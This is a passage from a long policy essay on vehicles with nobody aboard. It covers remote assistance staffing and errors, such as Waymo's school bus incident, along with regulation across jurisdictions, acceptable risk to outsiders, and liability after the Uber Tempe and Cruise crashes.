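The longer delay in reaching Waymo's staff in the Philippines, an extra tenth of a second each way, hardly matters when they need several seconds to read and answer a question. Markey's office treats the delay as a safety risk, which it would be if the staff drove the cars. The vehicle's response when the connection fails altogether is more important. Several of the companies say it will pull over or come to a safe stop, which is reasonable if there is somewhere safe to do so.

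### How many vehicles per person?

Waymo considers its ratio of staff to vehicles confidential, but it can be estimated from the company's letter. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, but many of those cars are parked or charging. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so if the cars average 20 mph, around 1,200 are moving at any moment, or 17 per agent. That is close to the one agent for every 15 to 20 cars that Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, disclosed in 2023.

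Sidewalk robot companies have said less about their remote workers. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that Kiwibot's workers in Colombia each handled up to three robots, sending them new waypoints every five to ten seconds. That arrangement was much closer to constant supervision than Waymo's system is. Aurora did not give Markey a ratio for its trucks.

An average ratio is also a poor guide to a bad day. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo later said that its cars had sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic signals, and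 the requests had piled up.

If 1,000 cars request help at once and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, 70 agents need about seven minutes to answer them all. A thousand human drivers at unlit traffic lights would each have decided for themselves. Staffing for the average day is therefore safe only if the cars can cope without an answer, and a car that copes by stopping in a traffic lane may block a fire engine.

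About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in the Philippines. Its more experienced event response team, which deals with crashes and the police, is entirely in the United States. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a congressman asked the Transportation Department to investigate the overseas staff. Guthrie's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* (2026) reports that Bot Auto, a driverless truck company, announced in August that it would use U.S.-based assistants.

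### When remote staff get it wrong

The clearest official account of a remote worker's error comes from the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car came upon a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, as the law required, and sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It didn't hit anyone. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. These findings are preliminary, and the board has not determined the probable cause.

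All seven companies had assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Software can do this when it has good evidence of its own. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car delays taking a suggested path because it has detected a cyclist about to enter that path. But the car in Austin had requested help identifying the bus's signals, so it had less basis for rejecting the answer. For a mistake this dangerous, the company could require a second person to confirm a "No" before the car moves.

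Markey's report raised the possibility that the agent lacked a US driver's licence or was looking at outdated video. Neither seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, the staff without US licences are overseas, and a delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't hide stop arms that stayed out the whole time. Moving all remote jobs to the United States would not have prevented this error.

NHTSA opened a new investigation on November 6 covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school bus incidents that prompted it happened after Waymo said it had finished updating its software to prevent them, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). It isn't clear how many of the incidents involved remote staff.

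The Houston crash was Tesla's third with a remote operator driving. In July 2025, an operator drove a car over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both times, a safety monitor in the car had asked for help, so the operator had a worse view than the monitor. We can't estimate the risk of remote driving from these three crashes because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over.

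These crashes were also hard to find in the federal data. Tesla entered the driver type as "None" in its report on the January crash, which is reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). Electrek found that the Houston report was the first in which Tesla entered a remote operator in that field, so a search of that field for remote operators would have missed the other two crashes.

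### Called in cold

A remote worker who has just connected to a vehicle doesn't know what a driver on board for an hour would know, such as that the road is icy or that the van ahead keeps drifting. Most research on regaining awareness concerns drivers inside the car, but it suggests how hard the remote job is. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a driving simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when asked to do so with no emergency. At 65 mph, a truck covers nearly half a mile in 25.7 seconds.

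Those drivers already had the road in front of them and their hands near the wheel. A remote worker, who may just have been helping a car in another city, will probably need at least as long. The safest arrangement is for the vehicle to slow down or stop before it needs an answer. Motional says its vehicles typically do this when they request help, but stopping first is much easier on a city street than on an interstate.

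Companies can also make the problem worse by hurrying people. Waymo judges its agents on how quickly and correctly they handle requests. Looking at the bus in Austin for a few more seconds would have done little harm.

Remote assistants can also get tired. Federal law limits a truck driver to 11 hours of driving, but autonomous vehicle companies largely set their own limits for remote assistants. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts by day or night, with lunch and other breaks.

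### What the law asks of remote staff

Virginia, Florida and Texas all require human oversight of delivery robots, but none limits how many robots one person may oversee or specifies how quickly that person must respond. A company could claim to be monitoring 20 robots with one employee and a wall of small video images. San Francisco's requirement that an operator stay within 30 feet of the robot makes that much harder.

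California now distinguishes between remote drivers and remote assistants, who advise but do not drive. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote driver needs a state permit, three years with a valid licence and a good driving record. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also meet commercial licence standards, take drug tests and obey the limits on working hours. A remote assistant needs a valid driver's licence and training for each type of request, but has no such limit on hours. Companies must explain how they decide the number of assistants to have available, but the rules set no minimum.

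The DMV told the California State Assembly that the licence can be foreign, so remote staff may work abroad. It makes sense to hold people who steer to a higher standard, but the Austin agent's one-word answer sent the car past a school bus even though the agent never touched a control. Rules could also consider how much harm a wrong answer might do.

Federal law has no licensing rule specifically for remote assistants, and proposals in Congress differ. One bill summarised by Holland & Knight would require remote truck drivers, and assistants who perform certain driving functions, to hold commercial vehicle licences and be located in the United States. It would also count time spent monitoring an automated truck as driving time. Legislative text from the Office of Rep. Fong would exempt automated trucks with no human driver aboard from the rules on working hours, drug tests and commercial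 licences.

Washington, DC, is considering going further than either. A revised bill from November would let a city department limit remote operators' hours and set the ratio of operators to vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). A fixed ratio would be easy to enforce but would soon be out of date if vehicles needed less help. A maximum waiting time, tested under blackout conditions, would address the danger more directly.

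Germany's technical supervisor has more specific duties than an American assistant. Besides approving manoeuvres and switching the vehicle off, the supervisor must contact any passengers and arrange for the safety of traffic once the vehicle has stopped. The vehicle must send its requests early enough for the supervisor to make a decision. German regulations require the supervisor to have a technical qualification as well as a driving licence. Technical training may help a supervisor understand a fault message better than most drivers would, but it is less obviously useful for interpreting what is on the road, such as recognising a school bus.

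Britain puts the main duty on the company. When a vehicle has no "user in charge" (nobody inside who could take over), its licensed operator will be generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The government has not yet settled the detailed requirements for staff. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised against allowing remote driving from abroad, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against the drivers.

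### Which of the seven jobs can someone do from a desk?

| Job of the person on board | Can a remote person do it? |
|---|---|
| Being protected by the rules | Nobody needs to when the vehicle is empty |
| Driving | Worse, and only at very low speeds |
| Taking over when automation fails | Only after the vehicle has slowed or stopped safely by itself |
| Working at the roadside | The talking, but none of the physical work |
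| Witnessing events | Yes, with good recordings, but only what the sensors pick up |
| Being punishable | Yes, if the law gives that person duties and can reach them |
| Sharing the risk | No |

Remote staff are most useful once a vehicle has stopped. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police came, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries and walked away from the car. If the child had been lying in the road, the agent could not have given first aid or stopped other traffic.

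A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how much can go wrong before anyone watching remotely understands what has happened. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. A driver who felt that impact would probably have got out to look before moving the car.

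## How much risk may a vehicle with nobody inside put on people outside?

Remote staff can't be hurt in a crash, so a vehicle with nobody inside puts all of its risk of injury on third parties, who did not choose to use it. An ordinary driver or passenger shares the danger and also benefits from the trip. Neither American law nor Britain's draft safety standard sets a separate limit for empty vehicles. The best reason to set one is that total road deaths can fall because an empty cab has no driver to be killed, even if more people outside die.

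### Consent, shared danger and profit

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that anyone distributing risk among road users should consider how vulnerable those users are and whether they chose or consented to the risk. Pedestrians never agreed to have driverless trucks pass them, but nobody asks them to consent to ordinary trucks either. Ordinary traffic is roughly fair because most people take turns imposing the risk. Someone who crosses a street today may drive down it tomorrow, putting a similar risk on others for a similar benefit.

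Drivers put each other at risk, but the people an empty vehicle endangers can't endanger anyone inside it. This difference is real, but children and adults who don't drive never had a fair exchange of risk with ordinary traffic either. For them, the lack of a fair exchange is a reason for stricter standards for every vehicle, whether or not it has a driver.

Having nobody aboard to share the danger matters less for heavy trucks than it first appears. More than four in five people killed in American large-truck crashes are outside the truck, so emptying the cab leaves most of the risk in place. If the ADS drives as well as the person did, a cyclist beside the truck is in no more danger than before.

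Profit is a weaker argument for a lower risk limit. Trucking companies with human drivers also make money while endangering the public, and cheaper freight may benefit shoppers who live beside the highway. A sidewalk robot's benefits are narrower, since one customer gets a meal while everyone else on the sidewalk has to walk around the robot. Profit is a good reason to make a company pay for precautions and to be sceptical when it says it can't afford them, but a regulator can't use it to determine how low the risk should be.

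### A vehicle that can give itself up

The main argument against stricter rules is that a vehicle with nobody inside may be safer for others by design. It has no passenger to protect, so it can be small and soft, and it can wreck itself to avoid hitting someone.

An empty pod can drive into a wall to avoid hitting people, but a vehicle carrying passengers would endanger them by doing so. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) reports that 76 percent of the 182 participants in one study thought it more moral for an automated vehicle to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a later study, participants still approved of such vehicles but for themselves preferred one that protects its passengers. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that automated vehicles should accept damage to property if that prevents injury to people.

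Having nobody inside a vehicle seems to be a reason to expect more from it. If a company can protect people outside more cheaply as a result, the law can reasonably require it to do so.

The advantage also varies widely between vehicles. A truck carrying 20 tons of freight can't be small or soft, and if it swerves off the road at 65 mph it may roll onto somebody else. Software will sacrifice the vehicle only if engineers design it to. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that most published methods of planning a vehicle's path consider only the risk from the automated vehicle's own side, or assume that everyone involved faces the same risk. The assumption of equal risk is wrong when two vehicles might collide and one has nobody in it.

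### Starr's thousandfold difference

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more risk people accept when they choose it themselves. Assuming that accident records reveal what society will tolerate, he estimated the risk of death and the financial benefit for several activities and plotted one against the other. The public seemed to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. A ratio like that would justify an extremely strict limit on the danger delivery robots pose to passersby.

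The number is not well supported. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data. Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted new curves. Risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities and the 1.8 power for voluntary ones, so the curves crossed and no single ratio separated them.

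Otway and Cohen also questioned the data. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave about $100. They still thought that choice and personal control affected what people would accept, but they considered any specific ratio speculative. The motor vehicle point is also awkward because the death statistics combine drivers, who choose the trip, with pedestrians, who don't choose to be hit.

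In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked volunteers directly to rate 30 activities and technologies. How much people dreaded each one, and how new or poorly understood it was, explained much of how risky it seemed. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online. The ranking of risks had hardly changed, but dread had more influence than before, and lack of choice and control contributed more to dread. Starr was therefore probably right that choice matters, but these studies don't give regulators a figure for how much stricter to be about risks people don't choose.

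Participants in the 2016 study also said how much safer each activity would have to be to be acceptable. For motor vehicles, the average answer was about eight times safer in one group and five times in the other. These figures are rough, since the same people wanted skiing to be seven to twelve times safer and found the risk of smoking more or less acceptable. But they suggest that people who demand much safer automated vehicles may also think ordinary driving is too dangerous, rather than be applying a double standard.

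### How safe people want automated vehicles to be

A survey described by Insurance Journal (2018) found that people would tolerate self-driving vehicles if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. The risk would have to fall a hundredfold, to about the level of trains and airliners, to be broadly acceptable.

A more recent British survey found less extreme demands. In December 2024, a representative sample of 1,000 people were asked whether they would use an automated vehicle at different levels of safety (Suraci, *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*).

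| Compared with a competent and careful human driver, the vehicle is | Would use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

People's willingness to ride in an autonomous vehicle is a poor guide to what they will accept from an empty truck driving beside them. When Pew Research Center asked Americans how comfortable they would be sharing the road with autonomous vehicles, only 7 percent said extremely comfortable and 14 percent said very comfortable. *An acceptance divergence?* describes a European Union survey in which 63 percent said they would be uncomfortable near automated vehicles as pedestrians and 55 percent said the same as travellers in conventional cars.

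*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reports that other research found pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than drivers did. These findings may be compatible, since someone on foot can feel uneasy near an automated car and still prefer it to one whose driver is looking at a phone.

Surveys from 2026 mostly show that people remain wary:

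- *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed between February and May were sceptical of the safety of autonomous ride-hailing. Only 5 percent had recently used it.
- In a Texas poll reported in FOX 4's *Poll* (2026), 36 percent of respondents in Austin, 25 percent in Dallas and 22 percent in Houston considered autonomous vehicles safe. At least 80 percent in each city wanted companies to report every collision. The poll came from SAVE-US, a group focused on autonomous vehicle safety, and FOX 4 gives no sample size.
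- YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy about driverless cars.

More exposure hasn't clearly made Americans more comfortable. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and automated private cars over those years, but more comfortable with fully automated trains.

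Few surveys ask specifically about vehicles with nobody inside. RABA Research's *RABA Texas Survey* (2023) came close by asking whether Texas should require a human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle on its highways, and 80 percent said yes. Respondents could answer only yes or no and weren't told what the operator would do, so the result is better evidence that people like the idea of someone being there than of how much risk they would accept.

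### Four ways to set the limit

Regulators can compare the risk from an empty vehicle with the risk from a compliant vehicle, a good human driver or current traffic, or they can set a numerical limit.

American law uses the first comparison for exemptions. One ground for exemption requires overall safety "at least equal to the overall safety level of nonexempt vehicles". The Nuro decision showed that this test can leave out how well the vehicle drives.

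Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) proposed setting the minimum at "equivalent". A draft United Nations regulation uses nearly the same standard. The UK government reasons that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one and partly because it might delay vehicles that would save lives.

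The draft turns this standard into ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the final version should go before Parliament in 2027.

Members of the public found the phrase "careful and competent" vague but mostly came to accept it as a benchmark. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people attended workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. The share of those surveyed who thought the benchmark was reasonable rose from 37.9 percent before the workshops to 72.6 percent afterwards. Participants accepted it only once they understood that it meant better than average. The sample wasn't representative, and the organisers had shown participants a graph that placed the benchmark well above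 the average driver, so the wider public may be harder to persuade.

The standard of a careful human driver may also be too low for an empty vehicle. It is reasonable to expect such a vehicle to steer into a wall to spare a pedestrian, though nobody expects a driver to do so if the crash could kill them.

Germany's ethics commission used the third comparison, with the road as it is now. It called for "a positive balance of risks", meaning less harm overall than with human drivers. The British Act has a similar second aim, that "road safety in Great Britain will be better" because of automated vehicles.

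Driverless vehicles can reduce total deaths and still leave people outside worse off. Suppose trucks with drivers kill 100 people a year, 18 in the trucks and 82 outside. Driverless trucks then replace them and kill 90 people a year, all outside. Ten fewer people die, which is a real gain, since truck drivers' lives count as much as anyone's. But eight more people die outside the trucks, and they had no say in the change.

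The British draft partly guards against this. Its sixth principle includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", though it doesn't define "disproportionate". The accident-prevention charity RoSPA had warned that aggregate comparisons with human drivers could hide important differences. A simple extra test for empty vehicles, which the trucks in the example would fail, would be to compare only the deaths and injuries outside the vehicle before and after.

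The fourth approach is a numerical limit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains its approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The idea came from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk for workers and the public. HSE's usual upper limits are a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. It treats a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that a company must make risks between these levels as low as reasonably practicable.

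A total of road deaths combines two groups with different risk limits. A truck driver is a worker who is paid for the job and can leave it, while a cyclist beside the truck is a member of the public, for whom the limit is stricter. When the cab is empty, only the public limit is relevant.

HSE's numerical limits suit factories better than roads. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads, or roughly 1 in 40,000 of the population, so road deaths could quadruple before the average risk reached HSE's limit for the public. Any sensible limit for driverless vehicles would have to be much lower. Regulators would also have to specify whether it applied to each company or to all of them together, since ten fleets could each stay within the limit but exceed it when combined.

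The British government decided against a numerical safety target for automated vehicles. It said that early fleets would be too small to show whether they met one, that risk varies between types of road, and that casualty figures arrive only after officials have authorised a vehicle. These are good reasons not to make a target a condition of authorisation, but weaker reasons not to apply one later, when fleets have driven enough miles.

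### How drone rules protect people on the ground

Aviation regulators already regulate aircraft that carry nobody. A small drone has nobody on board to protect, so American rules on flying over people focus on who is underneath and how badly the drone could hurt them.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first allowed small drones to fly over people only if those people were taking part in the operation, under a roof or inside a stationary vehicle. Taking part resembles consenting to the risk, while a roof or vehicle provides shelter. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) allowed more of these flights under four categories.

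| Category | What the drone must satisfy |
|---|---|
| 1 | Weigh no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams), with no exposed blades that could cut skin |
| 2 | Cause less severe injury than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) |
| 3 | The same test at 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), with tighter limits on where it may fly |
| 4 | Have an FAA airworthiness certificate and follow its operating limits |

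Categories 2 and 3 limit the injury a drone may cause, so a drone that crumples on impact may carry more energy than a rigid one. Rupprecht Law, an aviation law firm, points out that the first three categories reduce the energy of an impact, while Category 4 reduces its likelihood. A heavier drone can therefore qualify under Category 4 if its maker shows that it is reliable enough.

Limits on drones also depend on how many people are below. A Category 3 drone may not fly over an open-air crowd without a waiver. European regulators go further with a method called SORA, which rates the danger on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the population density beneath it. Road regulators could similarly require more evidence before a company sends vehicles past schools or along crowded streets.

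### Sixty joules or fifteen million

The table gives the kinetic energy of three vehicles, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. It also gives the most energy that could go into damage and injury if each vehicle hit a standing 170-pound adult and the two then moved on together. That second figure is ½ × mM/(m + M) × v², where m is the person's mass, M the vehicle's mass and v its speed.

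| Vehicle | Total kinetic energy | Energy available when it hits a person |
|---|---|---|
| 55-pound robot at 5 mph | 62 joules | 47 joules |
| 3,000-pound pod at 25 mph | 85 kilojoules | 4.6 kilojoules |
| 80,000-pound truck at 65 mph | 15 megajoules | 32 kilojoules |

The robot has slightly less kinetic energy than the same adult walking at 3 mph. Its energy exceeds the 34 joules in the drone rules, but a drone may hit someone's head, while a low robot usually hits the legs.

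The truck has far more total energy than the pod, but only about seven times as much is available to injure a pedestrian. Once a vehicle is far heavier than a person, extra weight makes little difference to that person, so almost all the remaining difference comes from speed. Weight matters much more to people in other cars. In a collision with a stationary 4,000-pound car, the truck would make about 15 times as much energy available as the pod would. Speed limits are therefore the better way to protect pedestrians, while weight limits and softer front ends can do more for people in cars.

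Energy explains much of how the law treats these vehicles. The robot may need only a city permit, the pod has to meet a short federal standard, and the truck comes under two federal agencies as well as state law. But energy doesn't explain why San Francisco requires a human within 30 feet of a sidewalk robot while Texas lets a company certify its own 40-ton trucks and send them out with no one on board. Part of the reason may be that sidewalk robots move among pedestrians and interstates have hardly any, though the people in cars around the truck face far more danger than anyone near the robot.

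Kinetic energy also doesn't measure harm that comes from something other than the vehicle's own motion. The robot in Tallinn injured bus passengers without hitting anyone, and a truck stopped just past a bend or a robot blocking a curb ramp can cause harm while having no kinetic energy.

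## Who answers for the harm when there is no driver to blame?

When there is no driver, blame for a crash passes mainly to companies. An injured person can sue them and a state can withdraw their permits, but prosecutors have found it easier to punish a company for misleading officials than for how its vehicle drove. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the company itself paid the penalties, largely for what it left out of its reports.

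### The safety driver in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe on the night of March 18, 2018, when an automated Uber car hit her at 39 mph. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* found that the automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to do so. According to Meyer (2019), Uber did this to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

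The board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of safety drivers and its failure to guard against their complacency. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's inadequate oversight of the testing. The board investigates causes and doesn't decide who is legally liable.

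Prosecutors pursued only one of these parties. The county attorney's office in Phoenix had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. The Yavapai county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a short letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

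The Phoenix office later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). ABC15 reports that completing the probation would reduce the offence to a misdemeanor. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

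### Was she a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Elish used the term for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, writes that this protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for a plane even while software controls almost everything it does.

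Vasquez fits this description only partly. She had a brake and a steering wheel, and her job was to watch the road. But she had no say in Uber's decision to rely on her alone for emergency braking, or in its decision a few months earlier to cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

The strongest support for Elish's idea is that the NTSB found fault with the driver, Uber and the state, while prosecutors charged only the driver. This could have happened without anyone trying to shield Uber, because a homicide charge is simpler to bring against one person who looked away than against a company in which many people each made part of a bad decision. Elish's idea allows for this, since a person can become a moral crumple zone by accident.

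Civil juries can divide blame more finely. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, a Level 2 system that the driver was supposed to supervise. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.

### What Cruise left out

The human driver who first hit the pedestrian in San Francisco fled. The Cruise car dragged her as it pulled over because its sensors didn't detect her underneath.

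According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees summarised the crash on a video call with NHTSA the following morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging didn't play. The written report that Cruise filed that afternoon also omitted the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the written account, even in a second report ten days after the crash.

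In November 2024, Cruise admitted to providing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks its terms within three years. The terms include a safety compliance programme and annual reports. Two regulators had also penalised the company:

- NHTSA had fined Cruise $1.5 million that September for incomplete crash reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).
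- California's utilities commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides, fined it $112,500 over allegations of a cover-up, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

These fines total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them, not for dragging the woman. According to press reports, Cruise also settled with her for $8 million to $12 million. California withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless cars, and the company stopped operating. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, ended its robotaxi business in December 2024.

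The Cruise case supports Elish's idea to some extent, because no employee was in the car to take the blame and the company took it instead. But the two crashes differ in other ways. Herzberg died, a human driver started the San Francisco crash, and Cruise misled its regulator. If Cruise had described the dragging in its first report, it might not have faced a criminal charge.

Even without a driver, individuals may be blamed as well as the company. The people Cruise identified as responsible for the false report lost their jobs, which seems fair if they controlled what it contained. A remote assistant who gives one wrong answer among hundreds in a shift would be much closer to the person Elish described, who is blamed for the failure of a system they had limited control over.

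### Tickets and crimes

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance instead. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) allows the officer to leave the notice in the vehicle with the registration papers, hand it to company staff or mail it.

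The notice carries no fine, but the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. The DMV investigates and decides what the company has to fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026).

A notice is probably better than an ordinary ticket, because a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a robotaxi company, while one software correction can change how every car drives. The weak point is that the DMV depends on the company to report the notices it receives. A company can lose its permit for not reporting them, but only if the DMV finds out.

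Parking tickets show that small fines achieve little. They go to the vehicle's owner, so police can issue them without identifying a driver. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that San Francisco issued 4,178 to Waymo in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026. The rate rose from about 80 a week to about 145, although Waymo was also carrying more passengers. The fines came to nearly $1 million, or about $120 each, which a company can pay while continuing to park illegally.

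Other states name a company as the operator so that traffic law applies to someone. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator when police assess compliance with traffic law. Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* makes the business that runs a delivery robot its operator. A remote worker who takes control of a robot for purposes outside the job becomes the operator instead. FindLaw also reproduces a rule that nobody becomes the operator merely by ordering a delivery or dispatching the robot.

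It is harder to convict a company of serious crimes, because most require proof that someone was reckless or at least grossly careless, and in a software company the relevant knowledge may be spread among dozens of engineers. The Californian utility PG&E did plead guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its neglected equipment started a wildfire, but investigators had years of maintenance decisions to examine. A false report like Cruise's is much easier to prove, since prosecutors can compare the document with the video.

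This gives companies a stronger reason to report crashes honestly than to prevent them. A prosecutor would have a better case over the driving itself if internal messages showed that managers knew of a dangerous fault and kept the fleet on the road.

### Suing over a delivery robot

Two people hurt by sidewalk robots have gone to court. Trudy Perez, the parking attendant knocked down at Arizona State University, is suing Starship and an unnamed remote operator. According to FOX 10 Phoenix, she alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot backwards into her. She also alleges that Starship was using the campus as a testing ground. Starship blames Perez's own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party, according to Carey's *Can You Believe It?* (2026). Arizona juries divide fault by percentage, and a defendant generally pays only its own share, so each of these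 defences could reduce what Starship owes even if none defeats the claim.

For her negligence claim, Perez has to show that Starship or its worker failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injuries. For her strict liability claim, she has to show instead that the robot was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Strict liability traditionally applies to companies that sell or otherwise supply a product, so Starship could argue that it isn't covered because it runs the robots itself and never supplied this one to anyone.

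The traffic rules help the injured pedestrian more than the supervision rules do. Under Counsel Stack's *Arizona Statutes § 28-1224* (2026), a delivery robot must yield to pedestrians, and a robot that reverses into one seems to have broken that rule. For supervision, the statute requires only a human agent who is "capable of monitoring or exercising physical control", although FOX 10 describes it as requiring active monitoring by a company agent. Starship may therefore have met the supervision requirement even if nobody was watching the robot when it backed up. The statute also treats the business as the operator "solely" for judging compliance with traffic law, which leaves a court to decide who pays for the injury.

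The cyclist hurt in Jersey City, Conor Shannon, is suing Avride, which made the robot, and Uber, whose delivery it was carrying. News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026) reports that a witness saw the robot pull into the street directly in front of Shannon. Avride declined to discuss the case but said it programs its fleet to obey traffic laws. A court might treat Uber differently, because arranging a delivery gives a company less control over a robot than building it does.

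No American court appears to have decided a claim for an injury caused by a sidewalk robot or by a truck with an empty cab.

Cost may keep many smaller claims from reaching a court. Someone hit by a human driver who ran a red light needs only a witness or a video. Someone who blames a design defect may need experts to examine the software, and many states require proof that a safer design was feasible. Few lawyers would take such a case for a $15,000 injury. The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have proposed a simpler rule, under which courts would hold a computer driver to the standard of a careful human and make the manufacturer pay when it falls short. The injured person would then have to prove that the vehicle ran the light, but not why. This seems fairer for ordinary crashes, since the company knows far more about its software than the injured person can.

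### Is there enough insurance?

Federal law requires an interstate trucking company carrying ordinary freight for hire to have at least $750,000 of liability insurance, whether or not the truck has a driver. The minimum hasn't changed since 1985, when $750,000 was worth about three times as much. A crash that leaves one person paralysed can cost several times the minimum.

Some states require more insurance for automated vehicles. California requires $5 million. A 2023 table from PropertyCasualty360, which may be out of date, lists the same amount for Vermont and Washington, which then allowed only testing. For Texas, it lists an insurance requirement but no special amount.

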